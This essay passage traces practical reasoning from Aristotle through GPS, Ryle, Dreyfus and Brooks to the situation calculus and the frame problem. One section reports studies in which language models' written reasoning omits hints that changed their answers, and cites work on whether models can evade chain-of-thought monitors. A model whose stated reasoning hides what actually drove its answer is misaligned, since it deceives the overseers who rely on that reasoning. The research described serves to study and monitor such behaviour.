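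The same treatise also covers action without deliberation. People skip obvious premises, such as "I am a man", and act quickly when they don't reflect. A thirsty animal wants to drink, perceives something drinkable, and drinks at once. Aristotle compares animals to automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases levers and strings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), the treatise offers a general theory of how animals move themselves, from insects to human beings. In the simplest case, an animal perceives something pleasant or painful, and its body heats up or cools down, which sets its limbs in motion. Thinking can take the place of perception in this sequence, but it doesn't have to. Aristotle's account of the thirsty animal is therefore closer to a machine that connects sensors to motors without a plan than to the planning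 programs often traced back to him.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Their description of it, printed in Computers and Automation (1959), treats a problem as a matter of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. GPS also needs a list of the differences that can exist between two objects, ranked by difficulty, and a table showing which operators affect which differences. It then uses a method called means-ends analysis, with three types of goal:

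- To transform object a into object b, GPS compares them, sets itself the subgoal of reducing the most important difference, and then tries to transform the result into b.
- To reduce a difference, it looks for an operator that affects that difference and sets the subgoal of applying it.
- To apply an operator, it checks whether the object meets the operator's conditions. If not, it sets the subgoal of transforming the object into one that does.

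Since the last of these leads back to a goal of the original type, the program can repeat the cycle as often as necessary. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrate the idea with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. In terms of the three types of goal, his reasoning goes like this:

1. The boy is at home and should be at the school. The difference is one of distance, and driving reduces distance.
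2. Driving requires a car that works, and this one doesn't. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop can fit one.
3. The shop will fit a battery only if somebody asks it to. The difference is now one of communication, and a telephone call would remove it.
4. The parent has a telephone that works, so he can make the call.

Their version ends at the telephone with "And so on", but the rest is easy to fill in. The parent calls the shop, the shop fits the battery, and he drives his son to school. They hoped that GPS might one day manage everyday thinking of this kind, but the problems they worked through in detail came from symbolic logic and trigonometry.

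In one example, GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It first detects that R is at the wrong end and applies a rule that swaps the two halves. Next it detects an "if" where there should be an "or". It tries a rule for rewriting expressions that contain "or", but to apply that rule it would first have to remove the "if", which is the problem it started with. It therefore rejects this subgoal and finds another rule, which turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q completes the derivation.

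GPS resembles Aristotle's procedure closely enough that it is now commonly described as an implementation of it, but a comparison of the individual steps only partly supports this description.

| Aristotle's deliberator | GPS | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the end as given | Is given the main goal, but evaluates goals before pursuing them and can reject them | The same for the main goal |
| Considers what would bring the end about | Finds a difference between the present object and the desired one, then an operator that reduces it | GPS uses the present situation from the start |
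| Prefers the easiest and best of several means | Deals with the most important difference first and tries the relevant operators in turn | Different, as GPS does not look for the best solution |
| Considers how to bring about the means | Turns the operator's unmet conditions into subgoals | The same |
| Stops at something he can do | Stops when an operator applies to the present object | The same |
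| Gives up at an impossibility | Drops a subgoal that is no easier than the goal it serves, and tries another operator | GPS can give up on a step without having shown that it is impossible |
| Does first what he discovered last | Does so for an operator's unmet conditions, but not for successive differences | The same in the nursery-school example, different in the logic example |

The last row shows most clearly that GPS does not always reason backwards. The parent thinks of the telephone last and uses it first, as Aristotle would expect. But in the logic problem, the swap GPS finds first is also the first step of the finished derivation, because GPS works forward from each new expression it produces.

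Aristotle's account also differs from GPS in what the reasoning is for. Aristotle credits people with practical wisdom if they deliberate well about what contributes to a good life in general, and he thinks a good choice requires the right desire as well as true reasoning. GPS has no equivalent of right desire, so it would apply the same method whether the goal were to get the boy to school or to poison him.

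Means-ends analysis has no documented debt to Aristotle. The 1959 paper cites work on computers and problem solving, but no philosophers. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, trace means-ends analysis to experiments in which students thought aloud while they solved logic problems. Newell and Simon analysed the recordings themselves and found that the students chose steps according to how well these would help them reach the goal. As a student at Stanford, Newell had taken every course the mathematician George Pólya, author of *How to Solve It*, taught there, but the early papers do not cite Pólya. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon says that the psychologists Otto Selz and Karl Duncker explored means-ends analysis before him. In the same passage he traces a different idea, that memory works by association, to Aristotle.

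A lack of citations doesn't prove a lack of influence, as Pólya's case suggests, but the well-documented debt to philosophers concerns logic. GPS's predecessor, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, by the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell, Shaw and Simon first tried geometry and switched to logic partly because Simon owned a copy of the book.

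Designers gained a method that did not depend on the subject. The Logic Theorist could do only logic, whereas GPS could use the same three methods for logic and trigonometry. But a person first had to supply the objects, operators and differences. In the nursery-school example, somebody has already decided that distance, batteries and telephones matter and that the colour of the car does not. Laird and Rosenbloom count this dependence on a person among the weaknesses of GPS, along with its tendency to go ever deeper into one line of subgoals without regard to the wider problem.

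Means-ends analysis also looks only one step ahead. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore added a method that leaves out details, solves the simplified problem and uses the solution as a plan for the real one. Someone travelling from Pittsburgh to California might likewise decide to drive to the airport and fly, and work out later how to buy the ticket. In a logic example from the 1959 paper, the first plan cannot be carried out, but the second works. The students in the experiments planned more flexibly than GPS ever did, switching between the outline and the details.

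### Ryle's regress

In his lecture "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1946) and his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that planning is what makes behaviour intelligent. He rejected what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering a rule or other truth about what to do and then acting on it.

Ryle replied that considering a rule is itself an act, which people can do intelligently or stupidly. A chess player might recall an excellent maxim about the endgame when it has no bearing on her position. If an act is intelligent only because intelligent consideration came before it, that consideration must owe its intelligence to earlier consideration, and so on forever, and nobody could ever act intelligently. Since people do act intelligently, some acts must be intelligent without prior consideration of a rule.

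This argument is compatible with planning. Ryle accepted that people sometimes stop to think and that it often helps. He denied only that an act must get its intelligence from a separate act of thinking. In support, he pointed out that a bad chess player might memorize every rule and piece of tactical advice a good player can think of and still play badly, and that a cook may make excellent dishes without being able to state a recipe.

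Ryle's own account was that knowing how to do something is a disposition, a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, which a person can have even if those circumstances never arise. Mere habits are dispositions too, so he had to say how knowing how differs from habit. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind tests her footholds, watches for mistakes and would do something different if the rock were wet, so she isn't moving her feet by blind habit. This account is similar to the accounts of goal-directed behaviour that appealed to what a system would do in other circumstances, and it has similar problems. An observer who sees one bull's-eye can't tell whether it was skill or luck. Seeing more shots will help, but it won't show what about the marksman makes the shots succeed, which the designer of a robot marksman would have to know.

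In the 1946 lecture, Ryle drew on a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true, and he is still adding premises months later.

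Carroll's regress is about premises, whereas Ryle's is about acts of thinking, which take time. The Tortoise would be stuck even with unlimited time, because he lacks the move from premises to conclusion, and no premise can replace it. Programmers also have to distinguish premises from the step that draws a conclusion from them. One of the operators that Newell, Shaw and Simon gave GPS takes the expressions "if A then B" and "A" and produces "B". If they had stored that rule as one more expression and left out the operator, GPS, like the Tortoise, would have had the premises but no way to draw the conclusion.

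A computer also shows how Ryle's regress can end. GPS looks up in a table which operators reduce a difference, but it doesn't use another table to look up how to use the first. The machine just executes the lookup instructions. This gives the intellectualist view some support, because it suggests that an agent could use stored facts for nearly everything, as long as some underlying machinery does not. But that machinery must then work well without using stored facts about how to do so, which was Ryle's point.

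### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In "Knowing How" (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected both Ryle's argument and his conclusion. They held that the regress needs two assumptions, namely that people use knowledge of how to do something whenever they do it, and that whenever they use knowledge that something is the case, they first contemplate that fact.

The assumption that doing something always uses knowledge how is plausible only for intentional actions. People digest food, for example, without knowing how to do it. The assumption about contemplation is plausible only if contemplating can be automatic. Stanley and Williamson borrow a case from Carl Ginet, in which someone uses his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without formulating this to himself. If automatic contemplation isn't an intentional action, it requires no further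 knowledge how, and the regress never starts.

Their positive argument starts from grammar. "She knows how to get to the station" looks very much like "She knows where to find the station" and "She knows when to leave", and it seems clear that the last two are about knowing facts. They concluded that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They also denied that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it, since they thought a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play.

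One difficulty is that a woman who can't ride a bicycle may watch a cyclist, point, and say truly that this is a way for her to ride one. She has apparently learned the fact, but she would still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answered that she doesn't grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics have objected that this brings back Ryle's ability under another name. The objection has some force, since only the practical way of grasping the fact distinguishes the cyclist from the spectator, and Stanley and Williamson largely leave its nature open.

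This dispute matters less to a designer than its vocabulary suggests. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a robot that balances on a bicycle may know a fact, but a designer couldn't necessarily give it this ability by adding a sentence to its database, because the information has to be in a form the robot can use to control the handlebars.

### Facts and procedures in programs of the 1970s

AI researchers had their own version of the dispute. Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about a blocks world and moved the blocks on request. Much of its knowledge about language and blocks was encoded as procedures. Other researchers, including McCarthy, preferred to state facts in logic and have a general reasoning program use them. In "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy" (1975), Winograd described the disagreement as AI's version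 of the old philosophical distinction between knowing that and knowing how, so at least the terms of the debate came from philosophy.

Suppose the hospital robot has to allow for the service lift being slow at mealtimes. If this is stored as a fact, the robot can use it to choose a route, to tell a nurse when the medicine will arrive, or to work out why an earlier delivery was late. An engineer can also correct it in one place if the kitchen gets its own lift. But the robot needs some way to find this fact among thousands of others at the right moment. A procedure that sends the robot to the other lift between twelve and one is fast and needs no search, but the robot can't use it to answer the nurse, and the engineer may have to look for several such procedures when the mealtimes change.

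Winograd saw this as a trade-off and looked for notations that would combine the advantages. One compromise was already in use. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell and Simon noticed that people solving puzzles often seemed to apply separate pieces of knowledge, each triggered by the current situation. They represented these as if-then rules, called productions. A rule such as "if it is mealtime and the cargo is urgent, take the main lift" is nearly as easy to read as a stated fact, but it runs without being called, whenever its conditions match the contents of the program's working memory. If several rules match, the system has to choose between them, and one of Newell's systems took the first in the list. This is a crude answer to Ryle's question of how an agent knows which maxim to apply, but it ends the regress.

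The approach was influential. Newell lectured on it at Stanford in 1967, and the lectures gave two listeners the idea of using productions in DENDRAL. DENDRAL was the forerunner of expert systems, programs that used large numbers of rules to reproduce specialists' judgements.

### Dreyfus on skill

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that both sides had made the same mistake. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that human skill doesn't consist in applying rules to facts, whether the rules are in a database or in a procedure. A rule applies only under certain conditions, and people recognise these conditions because they are already familiar with the situation. If a machine had to use further rules to recognise them, those rules would have conditions too. Dreyfus thus turned a regress like Ryle's against computers.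 (Researchers met a related difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged.)

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill in five stages, from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named. With some experience she also listens to the engine, whose sound is hard to capture in a rule. Later she chooses a plan and concentrates on what matters for it. The expert usually changes gear when it feels right, without deliberating. On this account, rules are like the stabilisers on a child's bicycle, and the beginner's need for them does not show that the expert still follows them unconsciously.

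Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus reported a small experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own. This is good evidence that he did not need the kind of conscious reasoning that adding numbers occupies, but not that he did no reasoning at all, because his brain might have been comparing moves in a way that he was unaware of and that the adding did not disrupt.

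Thomason gives similar examples. Most people crack an egg into a bowl with hardly any conscious reasoning, and table tennis leaves no time for reflection. But when researchers tried to write down in logic what someone has to know to crack an egg, the knowledge proved complicated and depended on a great deal of common sense. Thomason concludes that a theory of practical reasoning should also cover such cases. A follower of Dreyfus would attribute the complexity to the logical description rather than to the cook. The experiments in this dispute don't decide between these views, because both predict that the cook will crack the egg without stopping to think.

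Dreyfus's account of people has held up better than his forecasts about machines. Chess programs became stronger than any human by searching enormous numbers of positions, although he was probably right that masters don't play this way. The regress he described is a problem only for a machine that uses explicit rules at every level. GPS already wasn't such a machine, and neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write rules of relevance for them.

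### Brooks's robots without central plans

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the idea of acting without a plan further than anyone before him. A typical earlier robot, such as Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, used its camera to build a description of the room, worked out a plan from it and then carried out the plan. If someone moved a box in the meantime, the plan might fail. From the mid-1980s, Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots in layers instead. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander about, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors, and a higher layer could override a lower layer's signals without having to interpret them.

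One of these robots, Herbert, went round the offices collecting empty drink cans. The part that found cans drove the robot up to one and stopped it there, but sent no message to the arm. The arm had its own sensors for the wheels and began to reach out when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. An observer would probably have said that Herbert stopped in order to pick up the can, but no part of the robot contained a plan with these two steps. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks argued that it was better "to use the world as its own model" than to keep a description of it inside the machine.

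Brooks's approach sounds like Dreyfus's views, and readers have often linked the two. In the same paper, Brooks acknowledged that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger, but added that "our work was not so inspired" and that it rested purely on engineering considerations. Such an explicit denial is unusually good evidence that the resemblance did not come from philosophical influence.

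Herbert's method works when the things that matter are in front of the robot. In "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh objected that many human activities depend on things that are absent or have not happened yet. The delivery robot's task does too. It can go straight to the service lift at the far end of the corridor only if something in it registers, before it reaches the main lift, that the main lift is out of order. A robot like Herbert could go to the main lift, wait in vain and wander off. It might eventually reach the fourth floor, but the delay would make it of little use to the patient. In the 1990s, designers of mobile robots commonly combined the two approaches, using fast reactions to steer and avoid people and a slower planner to choose the route.

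### Networks that write out their reasoning

Language models combine acting and reasoning in a way that neither Ryle nor Brooks had to consider. Training gives them abilities that nobody wrote down as rules, but developers now also train many of them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To an outsider, this looks very much like what the intellectualist legend describes.

Writing out their reasoning certainly helps language models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever leads to a reward. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the right format, but supplied no examples of good reasoning. During training, the model began writing longer and longer chains of reasoning, and its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6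 to 71 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from the training itself rather than the writing, but it would be hard to argue that the writing contributed nothing.

Ryle's regress still applies to these models. Each sentence of the reasoning can be apt or stupid, and the model doesn't write another chain of reasoning to decide what the sentence should say. It produces each next word by a computation that doesn't use a written rule. So written reasoning can improve a model's answers, but it can't be what makes all of the model's performances intelligent, because writing good reasoning is itself one of those performances.

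In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in effect tested Ryle's bad chess player. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved it with a few discs and failed completely with more. Even when the researchers wrote the full solution procedure into the instructions, the models could not follow it beyond about the same number of discs.

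Critics such as Alex Lawsen replied that the test partly measured how much a model could write. Ten discs need at least 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767, and models asked for a program to produce the moves did well at sizes where they had failed to list them. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that the models couldn't reason. But having a procedure is still different from being able to carry it out, and a person with a pencil would also fail to carry it out somewhere in the first few hundred moves.

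What a model writes may also differ from what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features computed the approximate size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model gave the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. In effect, it had learned to add and to explain addition from different sources. Like Ryle's cook, the model had a recipe, but the recipe described a different method from the one it used.

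Here the model explained itself afterwards, but reasoning written beforehand can also mislead. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

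A model needs no intermediate steps to use a hint that gives away the answer, so these results don't show that written reasoning never affects the answer. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished such hints from ones so complicated that a model had to calculate something to use them. Given the complicated hints, the models generally wrote the calculation out. The text is then part of how the model gets to the answer, much as a person needs paper for long division but not for adding 2 and 2. Whether a written plan guides a model's action therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model, and this will change as models come to do more without writing.

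Language models already do some reasoning from ends to means that doesn't appear in the text they write. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, and it then wrote a line leading up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model had chosen the ending first and then the words that led to it, which is the order Aristotle described.

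Robots controlled by such networks combine written plans with unwritten skill. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in September 2025, generates sentences between movements about what it is doing. When someone asks it to sort laundry by colour, it generates a sentence assigning the white clothes to one bin and the rest to the other, then one about picking up the red jumper, and then perhaps one about pulling the jumper closer for a better grip. These sentences don't specify the angle of each joint, which the network computes directly from the camera images and the instruction.

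## What an agent can do, and what its actions change

Reasoning from an end to the means has to stop at something the agent can do. The hospital robot can plan a route through the service lift only if it can tell which actions are open to it and what each would change. "Can" is hard to define because a planner must treat several actions as possible although it will carry out only one. This is so even if the planner is a deterministic program, whose state and inputs already settle which action it will choose.

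### Could have done otherwise

Philosophers know this difficulty from the debate about free will. A determinist holds that every event has a cause that made it inevitable, so it seems that nobody could have acted differently. In 1912 G. E. Moore pointed out that, among the things we did not do, we constantly distinguish those we could have done from those we could not. He could have walked a mile in 20 minutes that morning, but he could not have run two miles in five minutes. Moore suggested that "I could have" means "I should have, if I had chosen", where "should" is an old-fashioned "would". A determinist can accept this, because a different choice would have been a different cause. According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), this conditional analysis goes back to David Hume and was widely accepted among naturalistic analytic philosophers until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it.

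In his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956), Austin objected that the "if" in "I can if I choose" does not introduce a condition. "I panted if I ran" implies that if I did not pant, I did not run. "I can if I choose" implies that I can, whether I choose to or not. It does not imply that if I cannot, I do not choose to. Austin compared it to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether you want them or not.

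A footnote in the lecture contains a more damaging example. Austin misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green. Nor does he mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. A believer in scientific explanation will reply that something must have caused the miss, so Austin could not have holed it. Austin thought that the ordinary word "can" reflects an older belief that an ability may sometimes fail for no reason.

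The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities describes a less drastic answer. The golfer has the general ability to hole short putts but lacked the specific ability to hole this one at that moment, and the conditional analysis is meant to cover only specific abilities. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with Lehrer's example, in which a man has a pathological horror of small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, so he satisfies the condition, but he lacks the ability because he is unable to touch one.

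Moore also considered a ship that could have gone faster, and took this to mean that it would have gone faster if its officers had chosen. Austin noticed that the choice here belongs to the officers and the ability to the ship. A machine that decides its own course has no officers to choose for it, so its designer has to explain what it could have done without relying on anybody's choice.

### Cutting the output lines

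McCarthy and Hayes explain what an agent can do by representing the world as a system of automata, simple machines that each have a state and send signals to one another. At each time step, an automaton's state determines the signals it sends, and its state and the signals it receives determine its next state, so the whole system is deterministic. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and feed signals into them from outside. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually make the condition true.

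Their example has three automata, whose states are the numbers a1, a2 and a3. All three begin at 0 and follow these rules:

- a1 goes up by 1 at every tick.
- Automaton 1 sends automaton 2 the signal s1, which is 2 if a1 is 0 and otherwise 1.
- a3 stays at 0 if it is 0, and otherwise goes up by 1.
- Automaton 3 sends automaton 2 the signal s3, which is 0 if a3 is 0 and otherwise 1.
- The next value of a2 is a2 + s1 + 2 × s3.

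The condition is that automaton 2 is in state 1. The following table shows a2 when the system runs undisturbed and when somebody supplies the signals of automaton 1 or automaton 3.

| Tick | Undisturbed | s1 always 1 | s3 always 0 | s3 always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

In the undisturbed system, automaton 1 starts in state 0 and therefore sends a 2, which takes automaton 2 past state 1. Automaton 1 sends 1s from then on, but automaton 2's state can only rise. If automaton 1 had sent a 1 at the start, automaton 2 would have gone into state 1 immediately, so automaton 1 can put it there. Automaton 3 can't, because automaton 1 sends the 2 whatever automaton 3 does, and automaton 3's signal can only add to that 2. McCarthy and Hayes thus give a clear sense in which automaton 1 can do something it is certain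 never to do.

This definition correctly implies that Austin could have holed the putt he missed, since some sequence of movements would have holed it under exactly those conditions. But it also implies that someone who has never held a golf club could have holed it. McCarthy and Hayes saw that their definition makes ability depend on an agent's place in the system rather than on what the agent is like, and they tried to make this less strange by moving the cut between the agent and the rest of the system.

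What a person can do depends on where we draw the boundary between him and the world. If we draw it at his joints, we can sensibly ask whether he can fit through a certain hole, but we must also say that he can jump over a building, because some motion of his joints would take him over it. If we draw it where nerve impulses reach the muscles, the limits of his muscles count, so he cannot jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never tried, because suitable impulses would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine an "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, which holds all his knowledge. If we draw the boundary between this organ and the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it, although he could dial the same digits if someone read them out to him.

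Even this cut doesn't explain why someone might say that he cannot leave without saying goodbye because doing so would hurt a child's feelings. Lehrer's man with the red sweets presents the same difficulty, since the obstacle lies in what he is able to decide. Narrowing the meaning of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does would make the word useless. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that no single notion of "can" is best and that people use several, sometimes in one sentence.

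The definition also needs refining for agents that react to their surroundings. No fixed sequence of movements will catch every ball, but a catcher who adjusts to each ball may catch them all. McCarthy and Hayes therefore distinguished between achieving a goal with one sequence of outputs, whatever happens outside the agent, and achieving it with outputs that depend on the agent's inputs. They did not know which version was preferable, but the second is clearly closer to what people mean when they say that someone can catch.

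What an agent can do may depend on how one divides the world into automata, but McCarthy and Hayes give a reason to think the usual division into people and things is more than a habit. They imagine a Martian who watches a meeting and treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. A second Martian, who sees separate people, can reply that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, as will become obvious when the meeting ends. McCarthy and Hayes argue from a rough count of possible automata that very few can be split into two parts that exchange few signals, so a second, quite different split of this kind would be an extraordinary coincidence.

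The same cut gives a meaning to "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit". We go back to yesterday's state, supply the signals for striking the match, and see what follows, which depends on whether the match was wet. McCarthy and Hayes thought a program needed such sentences to learn from its mistakes, because it has to work out which action would have succeeded.

### The safe and its combination

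McCarthy and Hayes used a different notation for practical reasoning, the situation calculus, because nobody knows a person's internal states well enough to write equations for them. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. A program can never describe a situation completely, but it can state facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when person p does action a in situation s. This situation need not occur, so a program can compare the results of actions before choosing one.

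Their example of an action is opening a safe with a key. With the names spelled out, the rule is:

If has(p, key, s) and fits(key, safe) and at(p, safe, s), then open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s)).

If p has a key that fits the safe and is standing at the safe, then the safe will be open after p opens it with the key. A description of a plan with several steps uses the result of each action as the starting situation for the next. A program whose goal is to open the safe can then look for a sequence of actions that it can prove will leave the safe open.

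A combination safe needs a different rule. If the combination is 34125, anyone who dials those numbers will open the safe, without needing a key or any other object. But a burglar who doesn't know the combination can't open it by following the instruction "dial the combination", even though he can physically make every movement required. This is also a problem for the conditional analysis, because one of the things he could try, dialling 34125, would certainly succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a recent version by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, on which someone can do A if trying some "practically available" action would lead to A. This version still needs an account of whether dialling 34125 is practically available to the burglar, and Mandelkern and colleagues do not claim to reduce that notion to anything simpler.

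McCarthy and Hayes added a term for p's idea of the combination. p can always dial this idea, if p has one. If the idea is the same as the actual combination, they say that p knows the combination, and a program can prove that the safe will open. This definition is enough for the proof, but it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. They also needed a separate term for a person's idea of a telephone number, and would have needed another for each other kind of information. A general term for someone's idea of a thing caused trouble, because their logic let them replace any expression with another for the same thing. If John's number is 321-7580, then anyone with an idea of the number 321-7580 would count as knowing that it is John's.

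Robert Moore of SRI International dealt with the problem more generally. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1977) combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985) criticised most work on planning for assuming that the agent already knows everything relevant. In practice, an agent must also consider whether it has the information to carry out a plan and, if not, how to get it.

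Moore's main idea was that the knowledge an action requires is knowledge of what action to take. Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, illustrate this with someone who wants to telephone Smith. She knows she must dial Smith's number and knows how to dial any number, but she can't tell whether that means dialling 221-1111, 221-1112 or 221-1113. In Moore's logic, someone knows what action a description refers to if the description picks out the same action in every situation compatible with what she knows. The burglar who happens to guess 34125 doesn't meet this condition, because for all he knows the combination is 34126.

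The account also covers conditional plans. To follow the instruction "if the main lift is working, take it, and otherwise take the service lift", the hospital robot needs to know whether the main lift is working. In his earlier work, Moore had to add this as a separate requirement. Later he treated a plan as a description of a sequence of actions, and the requirement followed, because a robot that doesn't know whether the lift is working doesn't know which sequence the plan describes. But an agent need not know everything at the start. Someone can sensibly plan to look up Smith's number and then dial it, as long as she will know what to dial by the time she has to.

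McCarthy and Hayes listed three senses of "can" that separate what is possible for a computer program from what it is in a position to find. In the first sense, a piece of code that would achieve the goal exists, whether or not the program has any information about it. In the second, facts in the program's memory imply that this code would work, by a proof the program can check. In the third, the program's usual search finds the code when given the goal. A weak chess program in a winning position can win in the first sense, but it may well lose the game.

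### What stays the same

A more serious difficulty came up when McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that if a person p looks up another person q's number and dials it, the two will have a conversation. They assumed that p has a telephone book and a telephone, that q's number is in the book, and that q is at home. They also had rules that looking up a number gives p the right idea of it, and that if p has a telephone and dials the number of someone who is at home, they will have a conversation. The conclusion doesn't follow, because these premises don't guarantee that p still has the telephone after looking up the number, or that q is still at home.

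They repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number changes neither of these things, but a realistic program would need many such statements. Each of its n actions leaves most of its m fluents unchanged, and in the worst case it needs a separate statement for every pair of action and fluent, or mn statements. With 50 actions and 200 fluents, that is 10,000 statements, nearly all of them as obvious as the fact that opening a safe doesn't change anybody's telephone number. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

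One of McCarthy and Hayes's suggestions was to borrow from programming. When a program assigns a new value to one variable, the others keep their values without the programmer having to specify it. If walking to the office assigns a new value to "location", everything else stays as it was. Shakey's planning system, STRIPS, soon used a similar method. Each action came with a list of facts it added and a list of facts it deleted, and the program carried all other facts forward. This is quick and works well in a simple world, but it is a rule for updating a list, whereas McCarthy and Hayes wanted a logic in which one could prove that a plan would succeed.

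### Endless exceptions

The telephone example has another difficulty, which would remain even if a program knew exactly what each action leaves unchanged. Looking up a number may fail because someone has torn out the page or inked over the entry, because the telephone company printed the wrong number, or because p is blind. Dialling may fail because the network is down or because q has fallen ill. A programmer can add a condition to the rule for each of these cases, but there will always be more cases, and a program that had to rule them all out before picking up the telephone would never make a call. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem.

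McCarthy and Hayes proposed adding "normally" to the statement that dialling leads to a conversation. The program may then conclude that dialling will probably lead to one, unless this conflicts with something else it has been told, such as that the telephone system is broken. They considered attaching a numerical probability to every statement instead, but objected that people rarely have the information to assign these numbers. They also warned that their own proposal might prove useless.

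Their proposal requires a kind of inference in which a new premise can remove a conclusion, as the news about the telephone system does here. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this. In the standard example, which Moore and colleagues give, we assume that a bird called Tweety can fly, and withdraw the assumption when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Moore's own logic for such cases concerned what a program can conclude from its own lack of a belief. For example, if the telephones were out of order, I would have heard about it, and I haven't, so they are working. This is a sensible way to treat exceptions that one would normally hear about, but it doesn't help with others, such as the page that someone tore out without telling anybody.

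McCarthy and Hayes hoped that "normally" might deal with the frame problem too, since facts normally stay as they are. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published an example that showed how this could go wrong. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. Anyone would conclude that the man dies, but the logics Hanks and McDermott examined equally allowed the conclusion that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Each story contains one departure from what is normal, since the man stops being alive in the first and the gun stops being loaded in the second. The logics therefore gave no grounds for preferring the first story.

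### Reiter's solution and the philosophers' problem

In 1991 the Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter, building on work by Edwin Pednault, Lenhart Schubert and others, showed how to avoid both the mn statements and the word "normally". Instead of going through the actions one by one, he wrote a single rule for each fluent, listing everything that can change it. For the safe, the rule would be roughly this:

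The safe is open after an action if and only if either the action opened it, or it was already open and the action did not close it.

Looking up a telephone number neither opens nor closes the safe, so the rule implies that the safe stays as it was. The same goes for every other action that doesn't affect the safe, including any added to the program later. For 200 fluents and 50 actions, Reiter needed about 200 such rules and another 50 stating when each action is possible, plus some simple statements that no two of the actions are the same. A loaded gun also stays loaded during a wait, because waiting isn't on the list of actions that unload it.

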